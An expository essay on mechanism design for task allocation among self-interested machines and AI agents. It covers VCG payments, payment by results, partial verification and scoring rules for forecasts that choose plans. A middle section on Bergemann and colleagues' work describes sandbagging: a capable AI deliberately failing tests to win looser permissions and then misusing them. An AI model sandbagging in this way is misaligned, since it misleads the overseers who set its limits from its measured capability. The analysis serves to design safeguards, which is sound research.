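The compensation cancels the machine's cost, so its payoff equals its bonus. Every machine therefore does best when the makespan is as short as possible, which is also the planner's goal. An honest declaration lets the planner find the best schedule, and working at full speed keeps the machine's own part of that schedule short.

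In Nisan and Ronen's example, two machines have these true times for three jobs:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Machine 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best schedule gives jobs 1 and 3 to machine 1, which takes 55, and job 2 to machine 2, which takes 60. If machine 2 is honest, machine 1 can do no better than be honest too:

| Machine 1's behaviour | Jobs it gets | Compensation | Bonus and payoff |
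|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, full speed | 1 and 3 | 55 | −60 |
| Claims 200 for job 3, to avoid it | 1 and 2 | 40 | −100 |
| Claims 4 for job 2, to get it | 1, 2 and 3 | 85 | −85 |
| Honest, but takes 100 instead of 55 | 1 and 3 | 100 | −100 |

Under this rule, even an honest machine ends up with −60, so it does better by not taking part. The planner can instead pay each machine its contribution, which is the best makespan without that machine minus the makespan with it. Machine 2 alone would need 260, so machine 1's contribution is 200. Machine 1 alone would need 85, so machine 2's contribution is 25. Neither machine now loses by taking part, but the planner pays 340 for 115 units of work.

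Nisan and Ronen show that the bonuses can be much smaller. Any bonus that rises with the machine's contribution gives the same incentives, so the planner can keep the total bonus below any positive amount it chooses. If it pays one percent of the contribution, the bonuses fall to 2 and 0.25.

In theory this removes nearly all the overpayment, but the reward for honesty shrinks along with the bonus. At one percent, machine 1 loses only 0.25 by understating its time for job 2, so it would gain from the lie if being chosen for the extra job were worth more than that. A planner that is unsure how much its components benefit from being chosen would need to keep the bonus large.

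The rule also works only if the run times come from a real audit, such as a clock that the planner controls. Suppose machine 1 keeps its own log and records 60 instead of the 55 it actually spent. Its compensation rises by 5, and its bonus stays the same because machine 2 finishes at 60 anyway. With one-percent bonuses, machine 1 can gain by overstating its time almost without limit, since each extra minute in the log adds a full minute of compensation and lowers its bonus by at most a hundredth of a minute.

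### Agents that report the costs of their actions

*Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning*, by van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang, applies VCG to multi-agent planning, where the planner builds one plan out of actions that different agents can take, and each agent privately knows what its actions cost. The agents also have their own goals, each with a reward, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward minus cost. As long as the planner always finds the best plan, no agent gains by misstating its costs or rewards, or by hiding actions it could take.

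But an agent may gain by claiming actions it can't perform. Suppose one agent would gain 100 from having a contract translated, and nobody can translate it. Another agent claims that it can, at no cost. The planner plans around this claim, and VCG pays the second agent 100, the amount by which it appears to benefit the others, even though the translation never arrives. The VCG payment depends on what agents promise, not on what they deliver, and the planner in the auctions above likewise assumed that the winner could do the job.

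van der Krogt and colleagues add a deposit. Before planning starts, every agent hands over a sum equal to the total reward of all the goals, and it gets this back only if its part of the plan succeeds. In the example, the false translator collects 100 and forfeits 100. The authors show that a smaller deposit would not be enough in the worst case. For an agent that honestly attempts a task and sometimes fails, though, a deposit this large could be ruinous. Components that may fail need different rules, which Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008), in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, set out to provide.

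Other researchers have used VCG in more specific planning problems. *Cost-Optimal Planning by Self-Interested Agents* (Nissim and Brafman, 2013) gives a centralised version for finding the cheapest joint plan and a distributed one that preserves the agents' privacy. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies vehicles, such as delivery drones, that must cross a shared space without colliding. Each vehicle's operator reports the value of arriving and the cost of each time step, and may exaggerate the cost of delay to get priority. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) also proposes a truthful payment rule for agents with private costs per step.

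Here the payments go the other way, and each agent pays for the delay it causes. Suppose robots X and Y need the same corridor and one has to wait three steps. Waiting costs X 5 per step and Y 2 per step. Y should wait, at a cost of 6, and X pays 6 for going first. If Y claimed a cost of 10 per step, it would go first, but it would pay 15 for X's delay to avoid a delay that costs it only 6.

### When the planner cannot find the best plan

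The proof that VCG is truthful relies on the planner always finding the lowest-cost plan, but planners often can't do this for realistic problems. No known method solves every large planning problem in a reasonable time, and Friedrich and colleagues note that the leading exact method for collision-free paths can take exponentially longer as vehicles are added. Planners therefore use shortcuts that find a good plan quickly. If such a planner keeps the VCG payments, honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

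For example, suppose a job has two stages. P can do stage one for 10, and Q can do it for 12. The planner's own tool does stage two, which costs 30 if it starts from P's output but only 15 if it starts from Q's. The best plan uses Q and costs 27 in total. A planner that picks the cheapest component for stage one without looking ahead chooses P, for a total of 40.

An honest Q gets nothing. If Q claims 9, the planner picks it and pays it 25, which is 40 (the cost of the plan it would find without Q) minus 15 (the tool's cost). Q makes a profit of 13 by lying. If P is honest, the plan without it would cost 27 and the tool now costs 30, so the formula pays P −3 for work that costs it 10. P would do better to overstate its cost and lose the job.

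Q's lie improves the plan, and van der Krogt and colleagues describe the problem this way. VCG ties each component's payoff to the quality of the plan, so a component that knows the planner's weakness gains by steering the planner towards a better plan. One such lie may be harmless, but the planner can no longer trust claims about cost, and good results depend on each component correctly predicting the planner's mistakes and the other components' lies.

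Nisan and Ronen proved that their compensation-and-bonus rule fails in the same way with any scheduler that gives a bounded approximation but sometimes misses the best schedule. In a case where it does, the machines could, one after another, declare an enormous time for every job that the best schedule would not give them. Once they had all done so, any other schedule would look so slow that the approximation bound would force the scheduler to choose the best one. The outcome could not have improved this way unless at least one of the lies had helped the machine that told it. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) extends the negative result for VCG to a wide range of problems.

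One repair is for the planner to fix a set of allowed plans before it sees any claims, and then always pick the best plan in that set. Researchers call such a planner maximal in range. The earlier proof still works, because the component gains most when a particular total is as low as possible, and an honest claim makes the planner minimise exactly that total, now over a smaller set. If the set contains both plans in the example, an honest Q gets the job and receives 25. If it contains only the plan with P, the planner spends 40 every time, but Q gains nothing by lying.

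van der Krogt and colleagues give an example from Blocks World, a standard test problem in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. Their planner moves every misplaced block to the table, together with any block in its way, and then builds the new stacks. This sometimes wastes moves, since a block could have gone straight to its final place. But when the agents' goals don't conflict, the planner always finds the best plan of this type, so the payments still make honesty the best strategy.

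Friedrich and colleagues use the same principle for path-finding. One of their methods draws a fixed number of random priority orders, plans the agents' paths one at a time in each order, and keeps the plan with the highest total welfare. Drawing more orders gives better plans but takes longer. The method calculates payments using only the plans it has already computed, so it doesn't have to plan again without each agent. In tests with dozens to hundreds of agents, their approximate methods were much faster than the exact one and produced more welfare than a simple truthful baseline. However, they don't guarantee how close the best plan in the restricted set comes to the best plan overall.

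A language model that reads the cost claims before writing a plan does not meet the condition for this repair, because the claims can influence which plans it considers and it may not pick the cheapest of those. It could come closer by listing candidate plans before asking for costs, then having a simple program add up the claims and choose the cheapest plan. The payments would then keep components honest about costs even if the list was poor, as long as they didn't collude and gained nothing else from being chosen.

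*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* proposes a different repair, the second-chance mechanism, which lets the planner keep its shortcut. Each component declares its costs and may also suggest other inputs for the shortcut. For example, Q could honestly declare 12 and suggest that the planner also try 9. The planner would run the shortcut with each number, compare the resulting plans using the declared cost of 12, and choose the one that costs 27. If the components are honest, the chosen plan is at least as good as the one the shortcut alone would give. The paper predicts that components with little time to search for useful suggestions would have no reason to lie, but it reports no test of this.

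## Payments and tests for claims of capability

The payment rules for cost claims assume that whoever wins the job can do it. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* gives a counterexample in which a film company kept sending rendering jobs to the lowest-priced contractor, which often failed to finish them. This was partly because the contractor was short of staff, which it knew before it bid. Bidders in the auction reported only their costs, so the contractor had no reason to mention the shortage.

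Asking each component for its probability of success and putting the answers into the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves formula makes things worse. That formula pays a component the amount by which it appears to benefit everyone else. In the earlier example, the job is worth 100. If B claims a 0.9 probability of success, the planner appears to gain 90 from it. Without B, the best choice would be C, with an expected net value of 25, so B receives 65. If B claims certainty, it receives 75 for the same work. A, whose cost is 40, can also profit by claiming certainty. It then appears to offer a net value of 60, takes the job from B and receives a payment of 60 whether or not it finishes, so it keeps 20 after its cost.

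Porter and colleagues explain why the formula fails. A component's cost matters only to the component, but its true probability of success affects how much the planner gets. A payment that depends on the claimed probability therefore rewards the component for claiming a higher one.

### Paying for the result

Their repair is to replace the claimed probability with the actual outcome. The planner still collects both claims and picks the component with the highest expected net value. After the work, it pays the winner:

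payment = realised value − best declared net value among the other components

The realised value is 100 if the winner completed the job and 0 otherwise. A negative payment means the winner owes the planner money.

If the reports are honest, B wins. The best alternative is C's 25, so B receives 75 if it succeeds and owes 25 if it fails. B spends 50 either way, so it expects 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 25 − 50 = 15. If A instead claims a 0.9 probability of success, it wins the job and the best alternative is B's 40, so A receives 60 if it succeeds and owes 40 if it fails. A's true probability is 0.6, so it expects 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 − 40 = −20. A would do better to report 0.6 and lose the job.

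| Winner | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Expected profit | What the planner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest | 75 | −25 | 15 | 25 |
| A, claiming 0.9 | 60 | −40 | −20 | 40 |

The winner's expected profit is its own true net value minus the best net value its rivals declared, which is 40 − 25 = 15 for B and 20 − 40 = −20 for A. The winner's own claims don't affect this amount. They decide only whether it wins, and an honest report wins in exactly the cases where winning is profitable. This is a second-price auction applied to net value instead of cost, so it covers claims about both cost and capability. If B padded its cost to 60, its payments would stay the same, and if it padded beyond 65, it would lose the job.

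The last column of the table is the same for success and failure. When B succeeds, the planner gains 100 and pays 75, and when B fails, the planner gains nothing and collects 25, so the planner nets 25 either way. The winner therefore bears all the risk, as well as the cost of its own false claim. Earlier, A's exaggeration cost the planner 20, but under this rule the planner keeps 40 and A loses 20. The same holds if A sincerely believes its claim of 0.9, which makes this one of the few rules that protect the planner from honest error as well as misreports. The error still wastes resources, since the planner and A together gain 20, while the planner and B would have gained 40.

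The rule also rewards effort. The payment for success is always 100 more than the payment for failure, so trying raises B's expected payment by 90 and costs it 50. If B took the job and did nothing, it would owe 25. Porter and colleagues note that many of their results still hold when components can fail on purpose to avoid the cost of trying.

A benefit from being chosen weakens the rule only in proportion to its size. A would overclaim if being chosen were worth more than the 20 it would lose by lying. If its rivals are honest, a component that gains 5 from being chosen would take work only from rivals less than 5 better than itself, so the wrong choice would waste less than 5.

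### Components that cannot pay

All this depends on the planner being able to collect money from a component that fails. B has a 90% chance of gaining 25 and a 10% chance of losing 75, which is the 50 it spent plus the 25 it would owe. Porter and colleagues assume that components care only about their average payoff. A small company might well refuse such a contract, and the paper offers no way to reduce the risk unless the planner can verify costs.

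Suppose the planner cannot collect the fine, so a component that fails is paid nothing. A would now expect 0.6 × 60 − 40 = −4 from claiming 0.9. It would still lose by lying, but only because it bears its own cost. If that cost were 30 instead of 40, the lie would earn A 6, even though A would be worth 30 to the planner, 10 less than B.

Suppose the planner also covers the running costs, as it might when it hosts the models itself. A's expected payoff from the false claim is then 36. Any component with some chance of success gains from winning and loses nothing by failing, so each does best to claim it is certain to succeed. The rule fails because these claims no longer distinguish the components, even though the planner still sees every outcome.

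Giving components money in advance so that they can afford the fines is expensive. To keep B from ending below zero, the planner would have to give it 75. The planner would also have to give A and C money, whether or not they won, because a payment only to the winner would be another selection benefit. At 75 each, the planner would pay 225 for a job worth 100. Porter and colleagues consider a general version of this fix and reject it because the payments would be unacceptably high.

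Economists know this problem as limited liability. In 1988 Michael Riordan and David Sappington showed that a principal can sometimes achieve the same outcome as with full information by tying the agent's payment to a later public signal related to what the agent privately knows. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) studies how to use such signals when the agent's losses are capped.

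How much the floor matters depends on the kind of component. A company can post a deposit. The planner can apply the whole formula to a model in training, because it can give negative rewards as easily as positive ones. A finished model that runs on the planner's own machines has no money to forfeit and bears no costs, so the planner can only threaten to withhold future work from it.

The planner must also be able to recognise success. Suppose A truly succeeds six times in ten but its output looks right 95 times in 100, like the fluent but faulty contract summary in Mittal's example. If the planner pays for work that looks right, A's false claim of 0.9 earns it an average of 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 40 − 40 = 15. The planner believes it is keeping 40 on every job, but on average it receives work worth 60 and pays 55, so it keeps 5.

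### Jobs that need several components

If the values of a planner's jobs are independent, it can apply the rule to each job and lose nothing. It can lose money when the jobs are worth more together than apart. Suppose a job worth 100 has two stages, each of which only one component can do, and the two components are certain to succeed at no cost. The planner gets nothing if either component is missing, so the rule pays each of them the full 100 and the planner loses 100. Porter and colleagues prove that when values combine like this, no rule can always choose the best plan, make honesty a dominant strategy, and protect both the planner and honest components from expected losses. The other properties are still possible if the planner is willing to accept losses.

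A second difficulty arises when one component can start only after another has finished. In an example from the paper, the planner gains 20 if a delivery arrives, and every attempt to carry it costs 1. Component D offers a direct route that works one time in ten. D can also carry out the first stage of a two-stage route, and E the second, and each stage succeeds half the time. The direct route is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. The two-stage route is worth 0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, because E attempts its stage only if D succeeds. The planner picks the two-stage route, and E expects a profit of 2.5.

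Suppose that D can never complete the first half but claims a 50% chance of success. E never starts, yet it owes 2 each time, because the rule charges it for D's wasted attempt and for the direct route that the planner did not take. E would do better to claim that it cannot do its half, so that the planner chooses the direct route. In the single-job case, the component that made the false claim bore the loss, but here an honest partner loses too.

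Whether honesty is E's best choice therefore depends on what D says. Porter and colleagues prove that when jobs depend on each other and their values combine, no rule can make honesty a dominant strategy while always picking the best plan and letting honest components expect to break even. Their modified rule gives a weaker guarantee: honesty is each component's best choice as long as the others are honest too, whatever their true abilities are. They could not show that this rule holds up against deliberate failure, since a component may fail at an early stage to avoid the cost of a later one. The weaker guarantee probably applies more often than the stronger one to AI agents that build on one another's output.

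A planner that can verify actual costs after the work can avoid both large fines and large payments by using a version of Nisan and Ronen's compensation-and-bonus rule that allows for failure and makes each bonus a small share of the realised net gain. With shares of one percent in the three-component example, A, B and C each receive 0.5 if B succeeds and owe 0.5 if it fails, for an average bonus of 0.4. B's worst possible loss drops from 75 to 0.5, and the planner keeps 38.8 on average instead of 25. But if A took the job with a false claim, its average bonus would fall only from 0.4 to 0.2, so a selection benefit of more than 0.2 would make the lie worthwhile. This rule, too, makes honesty the best choice only when the other components are honest.

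### Ability that a component can hide but not fake

Payment by results also discourages underclaiming, as long as the component acts only to maximise its payment. If B claimed 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would lose the job to C and forgo an expected profit of 15. But a component may benefit from looking weak in ways the payment doesn't cover. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points to the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which tie a model's release to its measured capability. If a lower score brings fewer restrictions, a model that favours fewer restrictions has a reason to score low. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and some models have done it in tests.

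Testing components before assigning work protects against overclaiming much better than underclaiming. A component that completes a difficult task has shown that it can do it. The planner learns less from a failure, because the component may have been unable to do the task or may have chosen not to.

When the claim is a probability, even a successful job is only statistical evidence. Suppose the planner sets ten test jobs and requires eight successes before it accepts a claim of 0.9. A component with a true probability of 0.9 passes 93 percent of the time, and one with 0.6 passes 17 percent of the time. More test jobs would widen this gap, but no number of them would stop the more capable component from failing on purpose to look like the weaker one.

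Economists call this kind of evidence partial verification. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled an agent whose true characteristics limit which messages it can send. A component reporting its ability, for example, can send any message up to its true level and none above it. They also identified the condition under which the revelation principle still holds, which is that if one type of agent can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can also pass as the third. Ability that components can only hide meets this condition, since a component can pretend to be at any level below its own.

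Real tests may not meet this condition. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, argued that it may be too restrictive and studied rules under which agents need not report truthfully. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* proves that finding the best such rule is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even with only two possible outcomes and agents that all have the same preferences.

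When components can hide evidence of their ability but not fabricate it, a planner can sometimes use a cutoff, accepting every component that demonstrates at least a certain level of ability. If every component benefits from being accepted, none gains by hiding ability and weak ones cannot fake it, so no payment is needed. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) offers this kind of evidence as a possible reason why organisations use cutoffs. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) gives a general method for working out what a planner must be able to verify to do without payments. Cutoffs stop working when being above the line is a disadvantage, as in sandbagging.

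### When a test can reveal what a component wants

Bergemann and colleagues apply partial verification to settings where only the AI agent knows what it wants, which actions it can take and how good its information is. A more capable agent can pass every test that a less capable one can, but not the reverse. The agent also chooses its own actions after reporting, so the planner has to guard against a combined deviation, in which an agent deliberately fails a test to get looser permissions and then uses them for something the planner did not want.

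The framework applies whether or not an AI system plans its deception. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways the same behaviour could arise. A model may recognise that it is being tested and anticipate how its score will affect its treatment. Or developers may repeatedly retrain or discard the models they catch misbehaving, leaving only those whose misbehaviour goes undetected, without any model understanding the situation.

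Their sandbagging example uses the same squared losses as the cheap-talk model. The agent can be pictured as making purchases for the planner. The right amount to spend is θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the agent sees θ. The planner wants the agent to spend θ, but the agent wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. The agent's capability c is the largest purchase it can carry out. The planner cannot check afterwards whether the spending was right, so it can only limit how much the agent may spend.

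If the planner knew the agent's bias and capability, it could work out the ideal limit. The limit has an effect only when the agent wants to exceed it, which happens when θ is above the limit minus b. In all those cases the agent spends exactly the limit. The planner therefore wants the limit to equal the average right amount across those cases, which lies halfway between the limit minus b and 1. Solving for the limit gives 1 − b. If the agent cannot spend that much anyway, a limit equal to its capability has the same effect, so:

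ideal limit = the smaller of c and 1 − b

A planner may face two agents that it cannot tell apart. The weaker one has a capability of 0.6 and a bias of 0.1, and the more capable one has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The weaker agent's ideal limit is 0.6, because its capability is below 0.9 (1 minus its bias). The more capable agent's ideal limit is only 0.5.

Suppose the planner tests both agents and announces these two limits. The abler agent always wants to spend at least 0.5, and usually much more, so it prefers the higher limit. It deliberately fails the harder part of the test, looks like the weaker agent, and gets the limit of 0.6. The planner can prevent this only by never lowering an agent's limit for demonstrating more ability. Its best option is then to give both agents the same limit, which makes the test useless.

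If the two agents are equally common, the planner's average squared losses are as follows:

| Limit | Loss with the weaker agent | Loss with the abler agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.167 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 for both | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| 0.6 for both | 0.027 | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| Ideal limit for each, if the planner knew which was which | 0.027 | 0.083 | 0.055 |

The best common limit is 0.6, which brings the planner close to what it could achieve with full information. Nearly all the benefit comes from having a limit at all. The best limit depends on the mix of agents, and drops below 0.6 once the more capable, more biased kind makes up over five eighths of them.

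The result reverses if the biases are swapped, so that the weaker agent has a bias of 0.5 and the abler one a bias of 0.1. Their ideal limits are then 0.5 and 0.9. The abler agent wants to show its ability because that earns it the higher limit. The weaker agent would also like the higher limit, but it cannot pass the test. The planner gets the same outcome as if it had known both agents from the start, and it also learns from the test which agent to trust.

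Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for a continuous range of capabilities, tests achieve the full-information outcome exactly when the ideal limit never falls as capability rises. This condition always holds if bias falls with capability. If bias rises with capability, tests add nothing over the best common limit, sometimes because the abler agents would sandbag, as in the first example, and in milder cases because the planner doesn't need a test. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, the ideal limits would be 0.6 and 0.8, but a common limit of 0.8 would work for both agents because the weaker one cannot spend more than 0.6.

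Bias might also be greatest at some middle level of capability. If so, the planner should give a range of agents the same limit, and allow more only to those that prove their capability is above that level.

These results assume that the planner already knows how bias varies with capability. The value of testing depends on this relationship, but a planner facing an unfamiliar model is unlikely to know it. Bias could plausibly fall with capability, if more capable models understand better what people want, or rise, if they pursue their own aims more effectively. The example can't show which is true, so it gives a planner no general reason to rely on capability tests or to drop them.

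Bergemann and colleagues call their paper preliminary and their examples deliberately stylised. In their model, a single number determines both the agent's capability and its bias, which is always towards doing too much. The agent sees the situation perfectly, and the planner can keep to its announced rule and enforce its limits without fail. Luck plays no part in test results. The planner cannot detect deliberate failure, so one that sometimes detected it would do better than the model predicts. The planner also uses only upper limits, which are not always the best possible permissions, though they came close in their simulations.

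The planner in the example offers no payments that depend on results, because it never learns θ. Elsewhere in the paper, Bergemann and colleagues show that a planner able to observe both the action and the situation exactly could get the outcome it wants by attaching a reward to every combination of the two. In another example, agents earn rewards for reports about one another. These rewards cost nothing and have no upper bound, which fits a training signal better than a payment to a company.

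The model also covers only one round of testing and permission. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* extends it to agents whose abilities and aims change over time, and treats what an agent can do and what the planner authorises it to do as separate quantities. An agent's behaviour then affects what it is later authorised to do, so the prospect of greater freedom can serve as a reward.

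## Forecasts that decide which plan is carried out

So far each component has made claims about its own work. A planner may also ask one component to compare several plans, no matter who would carry them out. Suppose plans X and Y are two ways to repair a faulty program, and the planner asks a component how likely each is to work. The planner carries out the plan with the higher forecast and sees whether it works, but never learns whether the other would have worked.

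The planner might reward the component according to the Brier score (1 minus the squared error) of its forecast for the plan that the planner carries out. Honest forecasts maximize the expected score when forecasts don't affect events, but here the forecasts also determine which plan is scored. Suppose the component tries only to maximize its score and believes that plan X has a 0.6 probability of working and plan Y has a 0.1 probability.

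| Report for X | Report for Y | Plan carried out | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | X | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | Y | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The component does better by giving X a falsely low forecast. If the job is worth 100, the planner loses 50 on average as a result. The planner would also have trouble noticing, because it never tries the plan with the false forecast of 0.05, and the component's forecasts are accurate for the plans it does try.

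An honest forecast of p earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is lowest, at 0.75, when p is one half and rises to 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. The score therefore rewards predictable plans, including those that nearly always fail. X would have to work more than nine times in ten before the component preferred it to Y. Here the component has no stake in either plan, and its incentive to misreport comes from the score itself, whereas in the earlier examples a component misreported to get the job. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) attributes the problem to the planner making only one decision, so it can observe a result for only one of the forecasts.

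### Always taking the best-looking plan

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010 for plans that either succeed or fail. Chen and Kash restate and extend their results in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011).

If the planner always carries out the plan with the highest forecast, no scoring rule can ensure that the component does strictly best by forecasting honestly for every plan. When plan X has the highest forecast, the forecast for plan Y affects neither the decision nor the score as long as it stays lower, so the component loses nothing by reporting 0.3 for Y when it believes 0.1. At best, the planner carries out the plan the component thinks best and gets an honest forecast for it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), summarizing work by Othman and Sandholm, notes that a score that treats success and failure alike, such as the Brier score, cannot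 achieve even this.

Othman and Sandholm found a score that does achieve it:

score = 2p − p² if the plan succeeds, and −p² if it fails

where p is the forecast for the plan carried out. This is the Brier score with 1 subtracted whenever the plan fails. An honest forecast now earns p² on average, which rises steadily with the chance of success. Honesty earns the component 0.36 from X, while steering the planner to Y would earn it 0.01. Talking Y up does not help either. If the component reported 0.7 for Y, the planner would choose Y, and the component would lose 0.35 on average.

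The planner must also switch between plans exactly where their forecasts are equal. Suppose it finds Y more convenient and picks X only if X's forecast is at least 0.2 higher. A component that believes 0.45 for X and 0.3 for Y would earn 0.09 by being honest. If it raised X to 0.5, the planner would choose X and the component would earn 0.20. Chen and Kash's extension solves this by scoring a plan's value instead of its bare success. The planner counts Y's convenience as part of what Y is worth, asks for the expected value of each plan, and pays:

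score = 2 × forecast value × realised value − (forecast value)²

If the planner sets the zero point of its value scale low enough that no plan has a negative expected value, the component again does best when the planner picks the plan with the highest value.

### Decision markets

A planner with several forecasters can let them correct one another. In the kind of prediction market that the economist Robin Hanson designed, forecasters can take turns changing a shared forecast. Each later receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A forecaster gains by moving the forecast towards the truth, and one with nothing to add earns nothing. Hanson also proposed decision markets, which hold a separate forecast for each plan. The planner carries out the plan with the best forecast when trading closes, and settles only the bets on that plan.

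Othman and Sandholm showed that their score, which works for a single forecaster, fails in a decision market. In their example, the market's forecast probability of success is 0.8 for plan 1 and 0.3 for plan 2, and the last forecaster to trade believes the correct figures are 0.8 and 0.75. If the forecaster corrects plan 2 to 0.75, the planner still picks plan 1, whose forecast hasn't changed, so the forecaster earns nothing. If the forecaster moves plan 2 to 0.81, the planner picks plan 2 and pays the forecaster for a large improvement on 0.3. By the formula above, the average gain is 0.20 (Chen and Kash report about 0.15). The planner ends up with a plan that works 75 percent of the time instead of one that works 80 percent of the time.

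A later forecaster with the same beliefs would earn nothing by restoring the forecast for plan 2 to 0.75, since the planner would go back to plan 1 and settle no bets on plan 2. So the wrong forecast can persist. The manipulation also carries no risk on average, because the forecaster earns zero if the planner chooses plan 1. Othman and Sandholm proved that every score suited to a planner that picks the highest forecast has a similar weakness.

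Chen and Kash point out that forecasters have no reason to manipulate the market if they trust it to reach the right figures in the end. But the last one to trade knows that nobody will correct its forecast. The planner could instead score each forecast on its own, without subtracting the previous forecaster's score. This restores honesty, but the planner then pays every forecaster in full, including those that merely repeat the current figures. Chen and Kash suggest using this method only occasionally, for a forecaster picked at random.

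### Giving every plan some chance

A single forecaster has a reason to be honest about all the plans if the planner might carry out any of them. Suppose the planner commits to carrying out the best-looking plan with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. It also divides each Brier score by the probability with which it chose that plan. In the component's expected payment, the probability and the division cancel:

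expected payment = 0.95 × (score for the favoured plan ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the other plan ÷ 0.05)

This is the sum of the two expected Brier scores, as if the planner had tried both plans every time. An honest component expects 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. Reporting 0.05 for X lowers its expected score on X by 0.55², or about 0.30, and gains nothing, because the component's expected total score no longer depends on which plan the planner favours.

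Chen and Kash proved a theorem that covers every rule for choosing between plans. Let G be the score that an honest component expects, as a function of its beliefs. A scoring rule makes honesty a best reply exactly when G is convex (bowl-shaped) and the score has the form:

score = G − (slopes of G × reported probabilities, added up) + (slope of G for the plan and result observed ÷ probability of choosing that plan)

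all worked out at the component's report. For a fixed report, the expected score is then a flat plane that touches the bowl at that report. A bowl lies on or above all its tangent planes, so a component with other beliefs would have done at least as well by reporting those. Without the division, the probability of choosing each plan would tilt the plane and it would no longer touch the bowl in the right way. If the bowl has no flat parts, honesty is the only best reply.

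The theorem also requires the slope to be zero for any plan that has no chance of being chosen. When every plan always has some chance, this requirement has no effect, so there is always a scoring rule that makes honesty the only best reply. When a different forecast for a ruled-out plan would not change the planner's choice, no such rule exists. Chen and Kash left open the cases in between.

One of their examples doesn't need large payments. The planner chooses each plan with probability proportional to its forecast, so X gets six chances in seven. It pays the component according to the sum of the forecasts and the sum of their squares:

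score = 2 × (sum of forecasts) − (sum of squares) on success, and −(sum of squares) on failure

An honest component expects 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37, which no other report can match. The planner's costs differ considerably between these methods:

| How the planner chooses | Average loss on a job worth 100 | Largest possible payment, in score units |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking plan 95 percent of the time, divided Brier score | 2.5 | 20 |
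| Best-looking plan 99 percent of the time, divided Brier score | 0.5 | 100 |
| In proportion to the forecasts | 7.1 | 2 |

The less often the planner carries out the bad plan, the more it must pay each time it does. A small company might refuse payments that vary so much, and a model in training would get most of its information about Y from a few very large rewards. Zhou and colleagues use the same division when checking a random sample of claims, and find that the variance of the payment is inversely proportional to the chance of a check.

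Committing to the draw is a harder problem in practice. After an honest report, the planner knows that Y will probably fail, so if the draw selects Y, the planner would rather run X. If the component expects the planner to switch to X, the forecast for Y is once again untested. Some plans are also too dangerous to try. If Y might erase the only copy of a customer's data, the planner has to remove it from the list before asking for forecasts, so it cannot use this method to find out whether Y is dangerous.

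Chen and Kash use the proportional rule to show that choosing the plan at random is not enough to make forecasters in a decision market report honestly. Suppose the market's forecasts for two plans are 0.8 and 0.7, and the next forecaster agrees with both. Honest reporting would leave them unchanged, but the forecaster earns 0.005 more on average by moving both to 0.75. The market then no longer shows which plan is better, and a later forecaster that agrees with the new figures has no reason to change them.

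Dividing each plan's separate score by the probability that the planner chooses that plan does work in a market, because both the new forecast and the one it replaced are then scored, on average, as if the planner had tried every plan. In Othman and Sandholm's example, correcting plan 2 from 0.3 to 0.75 would earn 0.2025 on average, and overshooting to 0.81 would earn 0.1989. Chen, Kash and others developed such markets in later papers. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same score to learning agents that advise a planner over many rounds, where the planner sees only the result of the action it takes in each round.

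### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

All these results assume that the forecaster cares only about its score, not about which plan is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents the hall.

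Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast is 0.5 or more, and the rental is worth 0.05 to the forecaster, measured in the same units as the Brier score. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4, reporting 0.5 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01 but gains it 0.05 from the rental. It would exaggerate whenever it believed the chance was between about 0.28 and 0.5.

Boutilier proposes subtracting the benefit from the forecaster's payment. The mayor pays the Brier score, minus 0.05 if she rents the hall. The forecaster's total gain then equals the Brier score whatever the mayor decides, so it has no reason to influence her. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty a best reply in this setting is a proper score minus what the forecaster gains from the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the mayor decides, as long as it can later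 verify what she decided.

The mayor must know how large the benefit is. If she knows it only to within a range of width δ, Boutilier shows that the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if she consistently uses the same point in the range for her estimates. With the Brier score, a range of 0.02 and the bound of δ, the forecaster would never shift its report by more than about 0.14, the square root of 0.02. It would shift its report only to push it across 0.5, and near that point the mayor is almost indifferent between the venues, so she loses little even when the forecaster misleads her. Boutilier suggests a score that penalises errors most heavily near the points where the decision changes. Keeping the decision rule secret also reduces the incentive to misreport, but does not remove it.

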